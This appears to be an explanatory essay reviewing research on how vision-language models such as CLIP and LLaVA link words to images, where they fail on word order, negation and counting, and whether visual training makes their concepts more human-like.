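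Text is a selective source because writers leave out what readers already know. People rarely write that a banana is yellow, or which muscles they use to sit down. This may be why text-only models do particularly badly on colour and action. More text can make up for some of the omissions, but it is an inefficient way to learn. A toddler learns what colour bananas are by being given one, while Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that a person would take 20,000 years to read the text used to train GPT-3.

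Text also contains patterns that don't come from perceiving the thing described. The embedding for "dragon" is close to those for "serpent" and "monster" in both English and Portuguese, although nobody has seen a dragon. A word's neighbours can therefore reflect how people talk about something without being evidence that it exists. A model can still learn from text that dragons are mythical, much as most people learn it from what others say or write.

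## How vision-language models connect words with images

Writers seldom mention that ripe bananas are yellow, but colour photographs show it. A vision-language model could therefore learn from pictures some of what writers leave out. It would have the visual part of sensorimotor grounding, but not the parts that come from touch, taste or action. How much the pictures contribute depends on the training objective.

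### Matching pictures with captions

The best-known model that learns by matching is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes how the researchers trained it on 400 million pictures from the internet, each paired with text. They searched for text that contained any of 500,000 words and phrases, and kept at most 20,000 pairs for each word or phrase so that common subjects would not dominate the data.

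CLIP has two neural networks. One turns a picture into an embedding, and the other turns text into an embedding of the same length. Both start with random settings, so at first a photograph of a horse is no closer to "horse" than to "teapot". The networks then go through contrastive training. At each step, a program takes a batch of pictures and captions and calculates the cosine between every picture's embedding and every caption's embedding. It then adjusts both networks to pull each picture towards its own caption and push it away from the others.

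The program makes these adjustments to reduce a number called the loss. If $s_{ij}$ is the similarity of picture $i$ and caption $j$ in a batch of $N$ pairs, the loss for picture $i$ is

$$L_i = -\log \frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}$$

The fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the right caption, and the loss is zero if that probability is 1. The temperature $\tau$ controls how much a small difference in similarity affects that probability.

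Suppose a picture of a horse eating grass has a similarity of 0.3 to its own caption and 0.1 to "a red sports car", and the temperature is 0.1. The right caption gets a probability of $e^{3}/(e^{3}+e^{1})$, or about 0.88, and the loss is 0.13, so training changes the networks only slightly. Now suppose the wrong caption is nearly identical to the right one and has a similarity of 0.29. The right caption gets a probability of only 0.52, the loss rises to 0.64, and training adjusts both networks much more strongly to pick up whatever distinguishes the two captions.

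The program also does the calculation in the other direction, matching each caption to its picture, and averages the two losses. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each picture was compared with its own caption and 32,767 wrong ones.

The researchers had first tried to make a model predict the exact words of each caption. It learned slowly because people write such different things about similar pictures. Predicting only which words a caption contains, in any order, taught a model to recognise objects three times as efficiently, and matching captions with images instead brought a further fourfold gain. The researchers chose matching for this efficiency, which is possible because a model can match a caption with its image without learning everything the caption says.

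### Feeding pictures to a language model

CLIP can only choose among captions it is given. In the other main design, a language model takes a picture as part of its input and can write about it. LLaVA (Liu et al., 2023) is a simple example. Its image encoder, taken from CLIP, divides the picture into small patches and produces a list of numbers for each patch. A small network called the projection converts each list into one of the same length as those the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the converted lists together with the words of the user's question.

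Engineers first train only the projection, then the projection and the language model together. In both stages the model has to predict the next word of a caption or an answer, and the loss is

$$L = -\sum_{t} \log P(w_t \mid \text{image}, w_1, \ldots, w_{t-1})$$

This loss can reward details that matching overlooks, since it counts every word separately. Take the caption "The dog is under the table". If the language model gives "under" a probability of 0.3 without the picture and 0.9 with it, using the picture cuts the loss for that word from 1.20 to 0.11. But in "The dog has four legs", the language model may give "four" a probability of 0.98 without the picture. The loss for that word is then 0.02, so looking at the dog's legs can barely reduce it.

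In *Vision-language models (VLMs), explained (pt. 2)*, Trott describes an experiment by Zhang and colleagues that traced how a vision-language model uses a picture to answer a question. The researchers blocked the flow of information between the picture and the words at different layers. Their results suggest that early layers copy information from the picture into the model's representation of the question, and that later layers use the combined information to produce the answer.

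Many newer systems do not fit neatly into either design. BLIP (2022) learns by matching captions to images and by writing captions. It also writes better captions for badly described web pictures and then trains on them, as Milano and Nolfi explain. Some later models learn from text and images together from the start, rather than adding images to a finished language model. According to Xie and Alanwar, most systems still convert images into tokens, the units in which a language model processes text. Companies then train their models further to answer questions, reason in writing before they answer, and use tools that crop or enlarge a picture. They publish few details of their leading systems, so outsiders cannot say exactly how those systems connect text and images.

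### Who is eating what

CLIP's text network receives words in order, so it could learn to distinguish "the horse is eating the grass" from "the grass is eating the horse". Contrastive training directly rewards this only if both captions appear in the same batch. If every caption had exactly one such reversed version among the 400 million training captions, the chance of the two sharing a random batch of 32,768 would be about 1 in 12,000 per pass, and only about 1 in 380 over all 32 of CLIP's passes through the data. The model can rule out nearly every other wrong caption just by detecting a horse and some grass in the picture.

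Yuksekgonul and colleagues reported in 2023 that CLIP and similar models often treated a caption as a "bag of words", largely ignoring word order. The models were poor at identifying which thing was doing what to which, and could attach a property to the wrong object. The researchers then added wrong captions to CLIP's training, made by swapping parts of correct ones. For example, they turned "The horse is eating the grass and the zebra is drinking the water" into a caption in which the zebra eats and the horse drinks. CLIP improved substantially, which is good evidence that the lack of such captions in its original training was part of the problem.

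The size of the improvement is harder to interpret. Hsieh and colleagues pointed out later in 2023 that many altered captions in tests of this kind are absurd or clumsy, like one in which a horse drinks grass. A program with no access to the picture can reject those, so a better score may partly reflect a preference for sensible sentences.

A test called What'sUp avoids this by using ordinary objects in equally ordinary positions. For example, a model sees a mug under a table and chooses among captions that put it on, under, to the left of or to the right of the table. In Trott's account, people got every question right, while the best model got 47.8%, against 25% for guessing, though the models tested were small by present standards. The same models made no mistakes on a similar task about colours. The researchers found that only about 0.2% of training captions contained a preposition of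 this kind, so even a loss that counts every word would rarely have rewarded the right one.

When an image contains several objects, a model also has to bind each property to the right object. A red square beside a blue circle involves the same colours and shapes as a blue square beside a red circle. In 2024 Campbell, Rane and colleagues found that leading models' mistakes with such scenes resembled the mistakes people make when they have only a moment to look. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) examined the inner workings of several models and found that the models use objects' positions to track which properties belong together, and that binding errors occur when this mechanism fails.

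Negation causes trouble for a related reason. Captions rarely mention what a picture lacks, so a model that has learned to connect "cars" with pictures of cars may put "a street with no cars" close to a picture of traffic. In 2025 Alhamoud and colleagues tested CLIP and similar models on captions with words such as "no" and "not", and the models often did no better than chance. Extra training on captions with negation considerably raised accuracy on multiple-choice questions, as similar training had for word order.

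### Three-legged chickens

Vision-language models have a different weakness in counting, where they seem to have the visual information but give the familiar answer anyway. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) tested five leading models on pictures of well-known things with one detail changed, such as a chicken with three legs or an Adidas-like logo with four stripes. The models answered every question about the unaltered versions correctly. Their accuracy on the altered ones averaged 17% across seven kinds of picture, and only 2% for animals' legs. About three-quarters of all their answers gave the familiar number or fact.

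Even the 17% average is inflated, because one of the seven kinds consists of yes-or-no questions about optical illusions, and guessing gets half of them right. Without those questions, the average is about 11%.

The counting errors do not seem to come from the image encoders. Vo and colleagues trained a simple program to read the number of legs from the output of image encoders, and it was right 95% of the time. The five main models are proprietary, so this evidence presumably comes from other models, but it suggests that the count reaches the language model and then has too little influence on the answer. The problem with word order is different, because contrastive training gives an encoder little reason to record differences in order.

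Vo and colleagues attribute the errors largely to knowledge that language models pick up from text. In support, they found that writing a name such as "Adidas" on the altered picture lowered accuracy by a further two to six points. But text cannot be the whole explanation, because the models also made errors on grids that the researchers had invented and nobody had written about. In these grids, the number of dots or marks in each cell followed a regular pattern, except in one cell. The models counted the contents of that cell correctly only 22% of the time, and more than half of their wrong answers were the number that would have fit the pattern. An expectation formed from the picture itself can evidently override what part of the picture shows.

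*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) is a larger and more recent test, with 554 pairs of ordinary and altered pictures. It tests 16 models, including two proprietary ones, GPT-5.6 Luna and Sonnet 5, on questions with four possible answers. *Seeing What Is Actually There* compares older models on ordinary and altered pictures of several kinds, including a set for counting.

| Test | Who answered | Correct on ordinary pictures | Correct on altered pictures |
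|---|---|---|---|
| Vo and colleagues | Average of five models | 100% | 17.1% |
| *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), counting | GPT-5 | 93.2% | 15.1% |
| *Seeing What Is Actually There*, counting | Claude Sonnet 4 | 84.1% | 19.5% |
| Alzahrani and colleagues | Average of 16 models | 91.6% | 49.5% |
| Alzahrani and colleagues | Sonnet 5 | 96.9% | 47.5% |
| Alzahrani and colleagues | People | 98.9% | 97.5% |

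The higher scores in *CounterCount* are weak evidence of progress, because guessing earns 25% and most of the counts are small. The human figures also slightly overstate people's accuracy, because they are the majority answers of 25 people per picture, which hides individual mistakes. Individuals working under a time limit scored between about 45% and 96% on Vo and colleagues' pictures. That is still far above the models, but it shows that people also make mistakes when they look quickly.

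Alzahrani and colleagues found that when models made mistakes on altered pictures, they gave the usual number of parts 77% of the time. Models overlooked a missing part much more often than an extra one. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so the models must recognise the parrot from the picture and then answer with the number parrots usually have. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised accuracy by 4.3 points, and so did a warning that some pictures had been altered.

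For most of these tests, the researchers switched off the models' reasoning before answering. Switching it on for four open models raised accuracy by only 3.8 points. Vo and colleagues had found that accuracy rose with longer reasoning up to a point, then fell. One model that could crop and enlarge pictures kept improving the longer it worked with those tools, but it used them for fewer than a third of the questions. Both of the newest proprietary models in *CounterCount* did worse on altered pictures than the best open model, Gemma-4-31B, which scored 64.6%. The problem therefore persisted in recent models, at least when they answered immediately. It is unclear how much of it remains in the strongest systems when they reason at length and inspect the picture with tools.

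Models don't always favor familiar knowledge over what a picture shows, either. In *Seeing What Is Actually There*, GPT-5 did better on altered industrial pictures (85.1%) than on the originals (72.6%). Models also respond to how reliable a picture is. Xie and Alanwar gave six models conflicting pictures and text, and compared them with an ideal observer, who would trust each source in proportion to its reliability. The models shifted in the right direction, but only 11% to 82% as much as they should have, and many answers copied the text.

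### Words from one child's point of view

CLIP learned from hundreds of millions of captions, far more than any child hears. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) asked how much a similar method could learn from one child's experience. They used 61 hours of recordings from *SAYCam*, a collection of videos from three young children who wore head-mounted cameras for about two hours a week. The recordings they used all came from one child between the ages of 6 and 25 months, and covered about 1% of the child's waking life.

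The researchers paired 600,000 still frames from one child's video with 37,500 transcribed remarks, such as "You need a spoon". A contrastive model learned to match each remark with frames from the same moment. Its image encoder had previously learned only from that child's video, without words.

The researchers tested the model by giving it a word and four video frames of the child's surroundings, from which it had to pick the one that matched the word. It was right 61.6% of the time for 22 common words, compared with 25% for guessing. When they trained a version on remarks paired with random frames, accuracy fell to 26.7%, so the model's success depended on words and sights occurring together.

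Cluttered frames and overlapping categories, such as "toy" and "ball", limited CLIP to 66.7% on the same test, only slightly above the child's model. On clean photographs of 64 kinds of object against a white background, CLIP scored 99.4% and the child's model 34.7%. The child's model often failed to recognize buckets and spoons that looked different from those in the child's home.

The model mistakenly connected "hand" with sand, because people mostly said "hand" while the child was playing in sand. Unlike a toddler, it had only the frame and the words, so it could not use the speaker's gaze to identify what "hand" referred to.

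Vong and Lake (2026), in *On the Robustness of Modeling Grounded Word Learning*, repeated the study with about 500 hours of automatically transcribed video from all three children. On 41 categories, the models trained on each child's recordings scored 51%, 49% and 43%, so the result does not depend on one unusual child. A model trained on separate videos of the first child did just as well on the original 22 words, so the result does not depend on recognising the training videos either. The models still recognised objects on white backgrounds poorly, scoring between 28% and 37%.

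With about three and a half times as much data from the first child, accuracy on the original test rose only to 63.2%. What people talked about may matter more than the amount of data. In the recordings used to train the least successful model, the parents often talked to each other about things that were out of view, whereas the first child's recordings mostly showed one parent playing with him. By one measure, his data contained nearly three times as many closely matched pairs of remarks and frames as either other child's. Three children are too few to establish the cause, but the explanation is plausible.

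These studies show that a simple learning method can connect some common nouns with what they name, using only a small part of what a child sees and hears. This is evidence against the view that children need built-in assumptions about meaning to begin learning such words. The studies do not show that children learn this way, and they mostly tested names for visible things.

### What the child does and the model doesn't

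The child with the camera helped create the model's training data by turning his head towards things and picking them up, and adults often named what he was already attending to. Vong and colleagues acknowledge that their model benefited from this indirectly. A model trained on web pictures lacks even that benefit. A photographer chose what to show, and somebody else may have written the caption for people who could already see the picture. The caption might give the family's holiday destination but leave out the mug on the table. Radford and colleagues examined an existing collection of 100 million photographs and found that many had only a file name for a title or camera settings for a description. Only 15 million remained after they kept those with a title or description in ordinary English.

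Both kinds of model learned from still pictures. A frame of someone pouring juice does not show that the amount stays the same, or which way the juice is going. Vong and colleagues expect this to make verbs especially hard to learn. Training on whole videos could help with movement, but the model would still learn only from observation.

Children can also act and see what happens. A toddler who asks for a spoon and gets a fork can protest, and one who wonders what is under the table can crawl there and look. Models trained on captions mostly cannot seek out the picture that would settle a question. Trott points out that this passivity may be a more important difference from human learning than their lack of other senses.

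Teaching a model to point may narrow this gap slightly. Molmo's developers trained it on examples of people pointing at things in pictures, so that it could count objects by pointing at each in turn. Vo and colleagues found that Molmo and another model trained in counting averaged 36% on their altered pictures, about twice the score of the five leading models. These two models differ from the others in more than their training in counting, so pointing may not explain the whole improvement. Molmo's training also gave it only examples to copy, whereas a child who miscounts is soon corrected by other people.

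## Whether visual training makes a model's concepts more human-like

Training on images could change how a model handles a word even when the input contains only text. People who have seen elephants can draw on that experience when they read about elephants, and training on captioned photographs might do something similar for a language model. To test this, researchers give the same text task to a text-only model and a version of it also trained on images, then compare how well each does or how closely its responses match people's.

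Two studies of visual training produced conflicting results. *Grounded Concreteness* (Roy, Wang and MacLellan, 2026) found large gains, especially on questions about concrete things. *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found hardly any. Both teams used matched pairs of models, which makes the disagreement more puzzling.

Other researchers made looser comparisons or used different measures. Studdiford and colleagues had 77 models judge which of two objects was more like a third, to check whether models trained on images gave more human-like answers. Oneata, Elliott and Frank (2025), in *Seeing What Tastes Good*, tried to predict the properties of objects from the internal representations of language models and image models. Bavaresco and Fernández (2025), in *Experiential Semantic Information and Brain Alignment*, compared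 models with people's ratings of their experience and with brain scans.

Higher numbers are better in every row of the table except the one that gives an error.

| Study | Models (text-only; with images) | Task and measure | Text-only | With images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roy and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B; Llama 3.2 11B Vision | Questions in words, % correct | 68.0 | 77.5 |
| Roy and colleagues | Llama 3.1 70B; Llama 3.2 90B Vision | Questions in words, % correct | 78.8 | 85.5 |
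| Yang and colleagues | Four pairs built on Vicuna, Mistral and Qwen2 | Questions about the senses, average % correct | 48.2 | 50.5 |
| Yang and colleagues | BERT; VisualBERT | Telling synonyms from opposites, % correct | 72.2 | 64.2 |
| Studdiford and colleagues | 77 models of both kinds | Similarity of 128 objects, $R^2$ with people | Baseline | 0.10 lower, after controls |
| Oneata and colleagues | Gemma; SigLIP | Predicting 278 properties, accuracy score above chance | 49.8 | 50.1 |
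| Oneata and colleagues | Gemma; SigLIP | Predicting ratings of 65 attributes, typical error | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Bavaresco and Fernández | SimCSE; MCSE | Similarity of 320 nouns, correlation with ratings of experience | 0.52 | 0.45 |

### Matched pairs of models

Roy and colleagues compared text-only and vision versions of Meta's Llama models at two sizes. Each vision version adds an image encoder and connecting layers to the text-only model. The researchers gave all four models 12,260 text-only questions from seven standard tests, which cover school science, physical problems, social situations and other everyday matters. They scored how concrete each question was by averaging people's ratings of its words, so a question about apples scores higher than one about justice. The vision models did better at every level of concreteness, and their lead was widest on the most concrete questions. We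 would expect this pattern if training on images of things helps a model to think about them.

PIQA, one of the seven tests, probably exaggerates the effect of visual training. It tests physical common sense and offers two answers to each question, so guessing would score about 50%. The smaller text-only model scored 35.3% and the larger one 54.0%, even though the larger one got 93% of the easy science questions right. These low scores suggest that the text-only models had trouble giving an answer in the required form. The vision models scored 71.9% and 74.5%. Without PIQA, the average gain falls from 9.5 points to 7.1 for the smaller pair, and from 6.7 to 5.4 for the larger. Because PIQA's questions are about physical objects, leaving them out might especially shrink the vision models' lead on concrete questions.

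The remaining gain is still sizeable, but some of it is unexpected. Apart from PIQA, the larger pair of models differed most on a test about social situations, where the vision model was 13.6 points ahead. On a test of general common sense, it was only one point ahead. Even photographs of people together show what things look like more directly than what people want or how they will react.

It is also unclear whether images caused the gain at all. When Meta released these vision models in 2024, it said it had trained the image encoder and the connecting layers but left the language model's parameters unchanged, so that the vision models would handle text as well as the text-only ones. If that is true of the versions Roy and colleagues tested, training on images cannot have reorganised the language model's concepts. The differences on questions without images would then need another explanation,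 perhaps which versions the researchers compared or how they ran them.

Their other evidence is weaker. The larger vision model's ratings of word concreteness were slightly closer to people's, with an average divergence of 9.4 against 10.1, where zero is a perfect match. But the researchers asked the models for ratings from 1 to 7, while the human ratings stop at 5. The vision models also drew on fewer of the surrounding words for concrete words. The researchers expected this because people seem to need less context for concrete words than for abstract ones, but the link was faint. In the larger pair, the correlation between concreteness and the spread of the model's attention was −0.10 with visual training and −0.02 without.

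Yang and colleagues wrote 1,400 multiple-choice questions that people can answer by imagining a scene. One asks whether your elbows are higher or lower than your hips when you stand with your hands behind your back. Another asks whether frying fish is louder than steaming it. Seven graduate students answered 86% of the questions correctly. Visual training raised the score in all four matched pairs of models, but only by 2.3 points on average, and the researchers concluded that it gave no clear advantage.

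That conclusion is fair, though the small gain was larger on questions about sight, where visual training would be expected to help most. The vision models improved by an average of 2.7 points on those questions and 1.4 on questions about the other senses. Four pairs of models are too few to draw a firm conclusion from this difference, and the results depend heavily on which models are paired. In one pair, the researchers compared Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct, which was trained to follow instructions, with a version of Qwen2-7B that was not.

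| Model | Questions about sight | Questions about other senses |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 39.9% | 73.1% |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 35.8% | 77.9% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct | 41.7% | 74.3% |

The vision model seems to have gained a little on everything compared with plain Qwen2-7B. Compared with the instruction-trained version, arguably the fairer match, it gained 5.9 points on sight and lost 3.6 on the other senses. The second result looks much more like a real effect of learning from pictures, but it comes from a single pair of models.

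The models in this study date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are out of date, but the kind of question they failed is still informative. The best model got 92% of the non-visual questions right, more than the students did, but no model got more than 61% of the visual ones. Many of the hardest visual questions require mentally turning, cutting or folding a shape, such as working out which way the bottom half of a "3" opens. A model could fail at this and still have an accurate concept of a 3's shape, so these scores may reflect poor spatial reasoning more than poor concepts.

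Yang and colleagues also tested whether a model's embeddings place an adjective such as "small" closer to its synonym "little" than to its opposite, "big". This is hard to learn from text because opposites occur in the same contexts. Sentences about a wet towel look much like sentences about a dry one. Visual training changed the scores of the four more recent pairs of models by less than a point. But CLIP, which learned from the start by matching pictures with captions, got 75.4% of the visual adjectives right, more than any other model. On adjectives for the other senses, it got only 65.1%, well below the 74.7% of BERT, an older text-only model.

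### Which objects seem alike

On average, the multimodal models that Studdiford and colleagues tested arranged objects no more like people than the text-only ones did. When the researchers controlled for size, instruction tuning and other differences, the multimodal models scored 0.10 lower in $R^2$. This would be a considerable loss, since the best of the 77 models scored only 0.49. But the estimate has a standard error of 0.05, which puts it at the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the sample included few multimodal models. The result is also correlational, so something else about those models may be responsible.

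In the same analysis, instruction tuning was associated with a score 0.13 higher, a difference slightly larger than the one for images and much more certain. One version of the model Gemma 2 scored 0.18 without instruction tuning and 0.44 with it. If two models in a pair have had different amounts of instruction tuning, the difference can easily hide an effect of images or be mistaken for one.

General ability did not guarantee a human-like arrangement of concepts either. GPT-5.4 matched people less closely than some open models with much lower scores on standard tests. FastText, a far simpler program that learns each word from its neighbours in text, did notably well. Simple patterns in text evidently contain much of the information people use to judge which objects are alike.

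Comparing the properties that people and models use to judge objects gives a more favourable view of visual training. In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (2025), Du and colleagues collected 4.7 million odd-one-out choices about the 1,854 THINGS objects from ChatGPT-3.5, which was given words, and Gemini Pro Vision, which was given pictures. They then scored each object on 66 dimensions, using much the same method that researchers had used to analyse human choices. Most of the dimensions made sense to people, such as being an animal or being food.

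The models differed from people mainly in how much weight they gave to appearance. People consider both what an object is and how it looks, so they may group two red objects of different kinds. The models relied more on categories, and the text-only model was especially weak on dimensions such as colour and shape. The choices of the multimodal model, Gemini, were closer to people's. But the two models came from different companies and differed in many other ways. Only Gemini saw pictures during the test, as the human participants had, so some of its advantage may come from looking at the objects rather than from having better concepts of them.

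Models that learn mainly from images seem to err in the opposite direction. Oneata and colleagues explain that Mahner and colleagues (2024) compared the dimensions behind human choices with those of vision models and found that the vision models relied more on visual cues, while people relied more on meaning. For example, people group a tomato with both a cucumber, because it is also a vegetable, and a red ball, whereas a text-only model might choose only the cucumber and an image model only the ball.

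### Properties that a picture doesn't show

If the concept TOMATO includes being edible, a model that has the concept should represent edibility somewhere. Oneata and colleagues looked for such properties in several kinds of models. They started from the list of features that people had named for 541 objects and reduced it to 278 properties. To fill in what people had left out, they used GPT-4o to label which of the 1,854 THINGS objects had each property. For each property, they trained a simple program to predict from a model's internal numbers which objects had it, then tested the program on objects left out of its training.

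SigLIP, an image encoder trained to match pictures with captions, scored highest, at 50.1. Gemma, a text-only model, scored within a third of a point of that. Swin-V2, trained on 14 million pictures without any text, still scored 47.0, while an encoder with random settings scored 15.4. The image models did surprisingly well on properties that pictures don't show, such as what a thing is for.

This is probably because certain properties tend to occur together. A photograph cannot show that something tastes good, but most things that taste good are food, and food is easy to recognise. A program that only detected food would do well on "tastes good" without any information about taste. Oneata and colleagues tested this and found that every model did better on properties that mostly belong to a single broad category, with correlations between 0.41 and 0.59 for the trained models. The high scores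 therefore show that pictures and text both lead models to the same broad categories, but they do not show that the models have the same detailed concepts.

The order reversed on another dataset, which contains people's ratings of 155 objects on 65 attributes, including brightness, pain and upper-body movements. The researchers predicted these ratings with smaller errors using two text-only models than using any image model. The ratings cover feelings and bodily experience, which are easier to write about than to photograph.

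The image models in this study were given pictures and the language models were given words, so the comparison does not show how visual training changes a model's understanding of words. In an earlier experiment, Jones, Bergen and Trott (2024) examined the link between words and pictures more directly. They adapted the task in which people read about a nail hammered into a wall and then see a picture of a nail. They tested whether vision-language models rate a sentence as a better match for a picture that shows what the sentence implies but does not state.

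The models were sensitive to implied colour and shape, but not to orientation or size. One model that also processed sound was not sensitive to implied loudness. For example, a model might match "the egg in the pan" with a fried egg but show no preference for a horizontal nail after a sentence about a nail in a wall. Even for shape, the models' judgments could not fully explain how the same sentences affected people. ViLT, which processes words and images together, predicted people's responses to shape better than CLIP despite training on far less data, so how a model combines words and pictures may matter more than how many pictures it has seen. These models are old, so their failures are weak evidence about current systems, but the results show that visual training can teach a model about some features of a scene and not others.

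### Two brain studies

Brain scans offer another way to compare models with people, and here too the results seem to disagree. Bavaresco and Fernández used scans of 36 people who had read 320 nouns one at a time and rated how often they came across each thing. Half the nouns named objects, such as vehicles and tools, and half named events. The researchers used representational similarity analysis to compare each model's internal numbers with the brain activity and with human ratings of each noun on 48 aspects of experience, such as vision, hand action and unpleasantness.

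The researchers mainly compared SimCSE with MCSE, which both start from BERT and learn to tell matching pairs from mismatched ones. SimCSE learned only from sentences, while MCSE learned from the same sentences and 83,000 captioned images. MCSE matched both the human ratings and the brain activity less well than SimCSE. VisualBERT also did worse than BERT, which matched the brain activity best of all the models, at 0.23. People's own ratings of the nouns matched it at only 0.27, so BERT came quite close to them. When the researchers looked only at more concrete words, the text-only models still did better, but by a smaller margin.

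Bavaresco and Fernández reached a more positive conclusion in another study, written with de Heer Kloots and Pezzelle, which was released in 2024 and published in 2026 at EACL, a computational linguistics conference. It compared models with brain scans of people who saw each word in a sentence or next to a picture. According to Yang and colleagues' summary, some vision-language models matched the brain activity better than models trained on one kind of input, but their results varied widely. Newer vision-language models that generate text tended to do worse than older ones.

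I think both results can be right. When people see a picture of a bird next to the word "bird", their brain activity will reflect the picture as well as the word, so a model that has learned from pictures has a better chance of matching it. Someone who reads "bird" by itself may imagine very little visual detail. The EACL study also tested more vision-language models, which made it more likely that at least one would beat the text-only models.

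### Teaching a vision model what people find similar

Perhaps models need to be trained on images differently. Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (*Nature*). People distinguish things at several levels, such as terriers from spaniels, dogs from fish, and living things from tools. The researchers found that leading vision models tended to miss the broad levels. A model might distinguish dog breeds very well, yet fail to treat a dog as more similar to a fish than to a furry slipper.

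The human odd-one-out choices cover too few pictures to retrain a large model, so the researchers first used them to adjust an existing image model until it predicted people's choices well. They then used this "teacher" model to generate far more choices about other pictures, and trained several vision models to arrange those pictures as the teacher did. Afterwards, the models agreed better with people on a range of similarity tests, including new human judgments the team had collected at several levels. They also did better on practical tasks, such as recognising things in unfamiliar kinds of picture.

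The vision models had already learned from enormous numbers of images, some of them with captions, yet they still didn't group things into the broad categories people use. This is good evidence that images, at least under the usual training methods, are not enough to produce a human-like arrangement of concepts. The models had still learned the difference between animals and slippers. A fairly small adjustment based on people's judgments turned one model into a good predictor of human choices, which suggests that the information was already there but had too little influence on which things the model treated as alike. The judgments mainly added information about how much each difference matters.

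That addition is closer to social grounding than to sensorimotor grounding, because it comes from other people's judgments and involves no new perception. Earlier work is consistent with this. Oneata and colleagues report that in a 2023 study by Muttenthaler's group, vision models trained with language on large collections arranged objects more like people do than smaller models trained on category labels or images alone did. Captions also contain human judgments about what is worth mentioning in a picture.

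### Three explanations of the conflict

The studies seem to conflict partly because they measure different things. Roy and colleagues and Yang and colleagues counted correct answers, whereas Studdiford and colleagues compared how models and people organise objects. A model can get more answers right without organising its concepts more as people do. People also make mistakes. On questions about attributes of colours, such as whether burgundy is a more purplish or a more orangish red, the graduate students were right only 66% of the time. The choice of words also matters, because every object in THINGS can be photographed, whereas half of the nouns in the study by Bavaresco and Fernández name events.

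Instruction tuning complicates nearly all of these comparisons. It is the most likely reason that Qwen2's results depend so much on which model it is paired with, and answer-format problems probably account for the low PIQA scores. I therefore put little weight on the size of the gains that Roy and colleagues found until somebody repeats the experiment with stricter matching and with other model families, which the researchers themselves propose testing.

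Another explanation is that text already supplies most of the knowledge the tests require, so images would add little. The near tie between Gemma and SigLIP fits this explanation well, as does the good performance of FastText. Results from Yang and colleagues also support it. When they trained GPT-4o mini on some of their written questions and tested it on others, its score rose from 58% to 79%. Its score on the visual questions rose from 51% to 76%, although the training added no new pictures. However, some of the improvement may come from familiarity with the style of the questions, and the same training did not help the Qwen2 models significantly.

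If this explanation is right, images should help most where writers leave things out. There is some evidence that they do. CLIP did best on visual adjectives, and Gemini Pro Vision was closer to people than ChatGPT-3.5, whose dimensions were weak on colour and shape. In the ratings that Xu and colleagues collected, GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on the scales most closely related to sight. Yang and colleagues also cite a 2021 study by Pezzelle and colleagues in which multimodal models matched human judgments of word similarity better than BERT did, but only for concrete words. None of these results is conclusive, but the pattern recurs with different models and measures.

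A third explanation is that training on images damages what a model has learned from language. This can explain losses, whereas the richness of text can explain only why gains are small. Captions are short and mostly describe what anyone can see, so a model that adjusts its parameters to fit millions of them may lose distinctions it learned from books and encyclopedias. The results for VisualBERT, which starts from BERT's parameters, fit this explanation. It did 4.9 points worse than BERT on visual adjectives and 12.3 points worse on adjectives for the other senses. The second drop would be larger because captions seldom mention how something smells or feels.

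It is less clear that the pictures themselves cause the loss. SimCSE, which was trained only on text, also matched the brain scans less well than the BERT model it started from, so further training of any kind may disturb knowledge of single words. The best way to separate these causes would be to train one copy of a model on captioned pictures and another on the same captions alone. Yun and colleagues did something close to this in 2021 with VisualBERT and a similar model, VideoBERT. According to Yang and colleagues, the versions trained with images did not significantly outperform their text-only variants on tasks that included physical common sense. This suggests that the pictures added little to those early models, and that the captions were at least partly responsible for what the models lost.

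Engineers can also avoid much of the damage by leaving the language model's parameters unchanged, as Meta said it did, or by keeping ordinary text in the training data. In the largest pair that Yang and colleagues tested, with 72 billion parameters, the vision model did no worse than the language model on questions about sight or, on average, on those about the other senses. But freezing a language model's parameters, which preserves what it learned from text, also prevents sight from improving its concepts. Training on a million pictures of apples will not change how it handles the word "apple" when no picture is present.

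The evidence suggests that training on pictures helps a little with words about visible things but does not make a model's concepts more human-like in general. This is less surprising given that people born blind judge most everyday objects much as sighted people do. If sight makes only a modest difference to people's concepts, we should not expect it to transform those of a model that has read millions of descriptions by sighted writers.

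### The senses and actions that remain untested

These studies test models on words for every sense, but almost all of the models learned only from text and still images. Asking such a model whether coffee is bitter shows what it has learned about taste from text and images, but not what tasting coffee would add. To find that out, researchers would need to compare a model trained on recorded tastes with one that wasn't, and there is no vast collection of recorded tastes to train on.

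A little research has also examined hearing. Bavaresco and Fernández included CLAP, a model trained to match about 630,000 sound recordings with captions. Its correlation was 0.03 with people's ratings of experience and zero with brain activity. This was a poor test of hearing, because most of the nouns had little to do with sound and CLAP's training may have damaged the language knowledge it started with. Nobody has yet shown a benefit from sound, and that is all we can conclude from this result and the failure on loudness that Jones and colleagues found.

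Engineers have begun to train models on touch as well. Yang and colleagues mention several systems from 2024 that combine touch-sensor readings with images and text, but none of the published comparisons with human concepts described here include them. Touch would be especially useful to test because people born blind can use it to learn shape and texture. If adding touch data made a model's judgments of texture more human-like, but not its judgments of colour, that would be much better evidence for sensorimotor grounding than a general rise in scores.

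Smell, balance and internal sensations such as hunger or a racing heart remain untested in this sense, as do most actions. This is a large gap because text-only models did worst on ratings for actions of the hand, foot and mouth, and still photographs convey little about how an action such as kicking feels. A robot that learned words while handling objects could help fill the gap, but researchers would also need to train a copy on recordings of the same scenes without letting it act. Otherwise, they could not tell whether the robot had learned from moving its hand or from watching it move.

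## Whether models learn from social interaction as people do

Children have people who react to what they say, which a robot that only handled objects would still lack. A language model could get social experience from text that records other people's conversations, from training on human ratings of its answers, or from live conversation.

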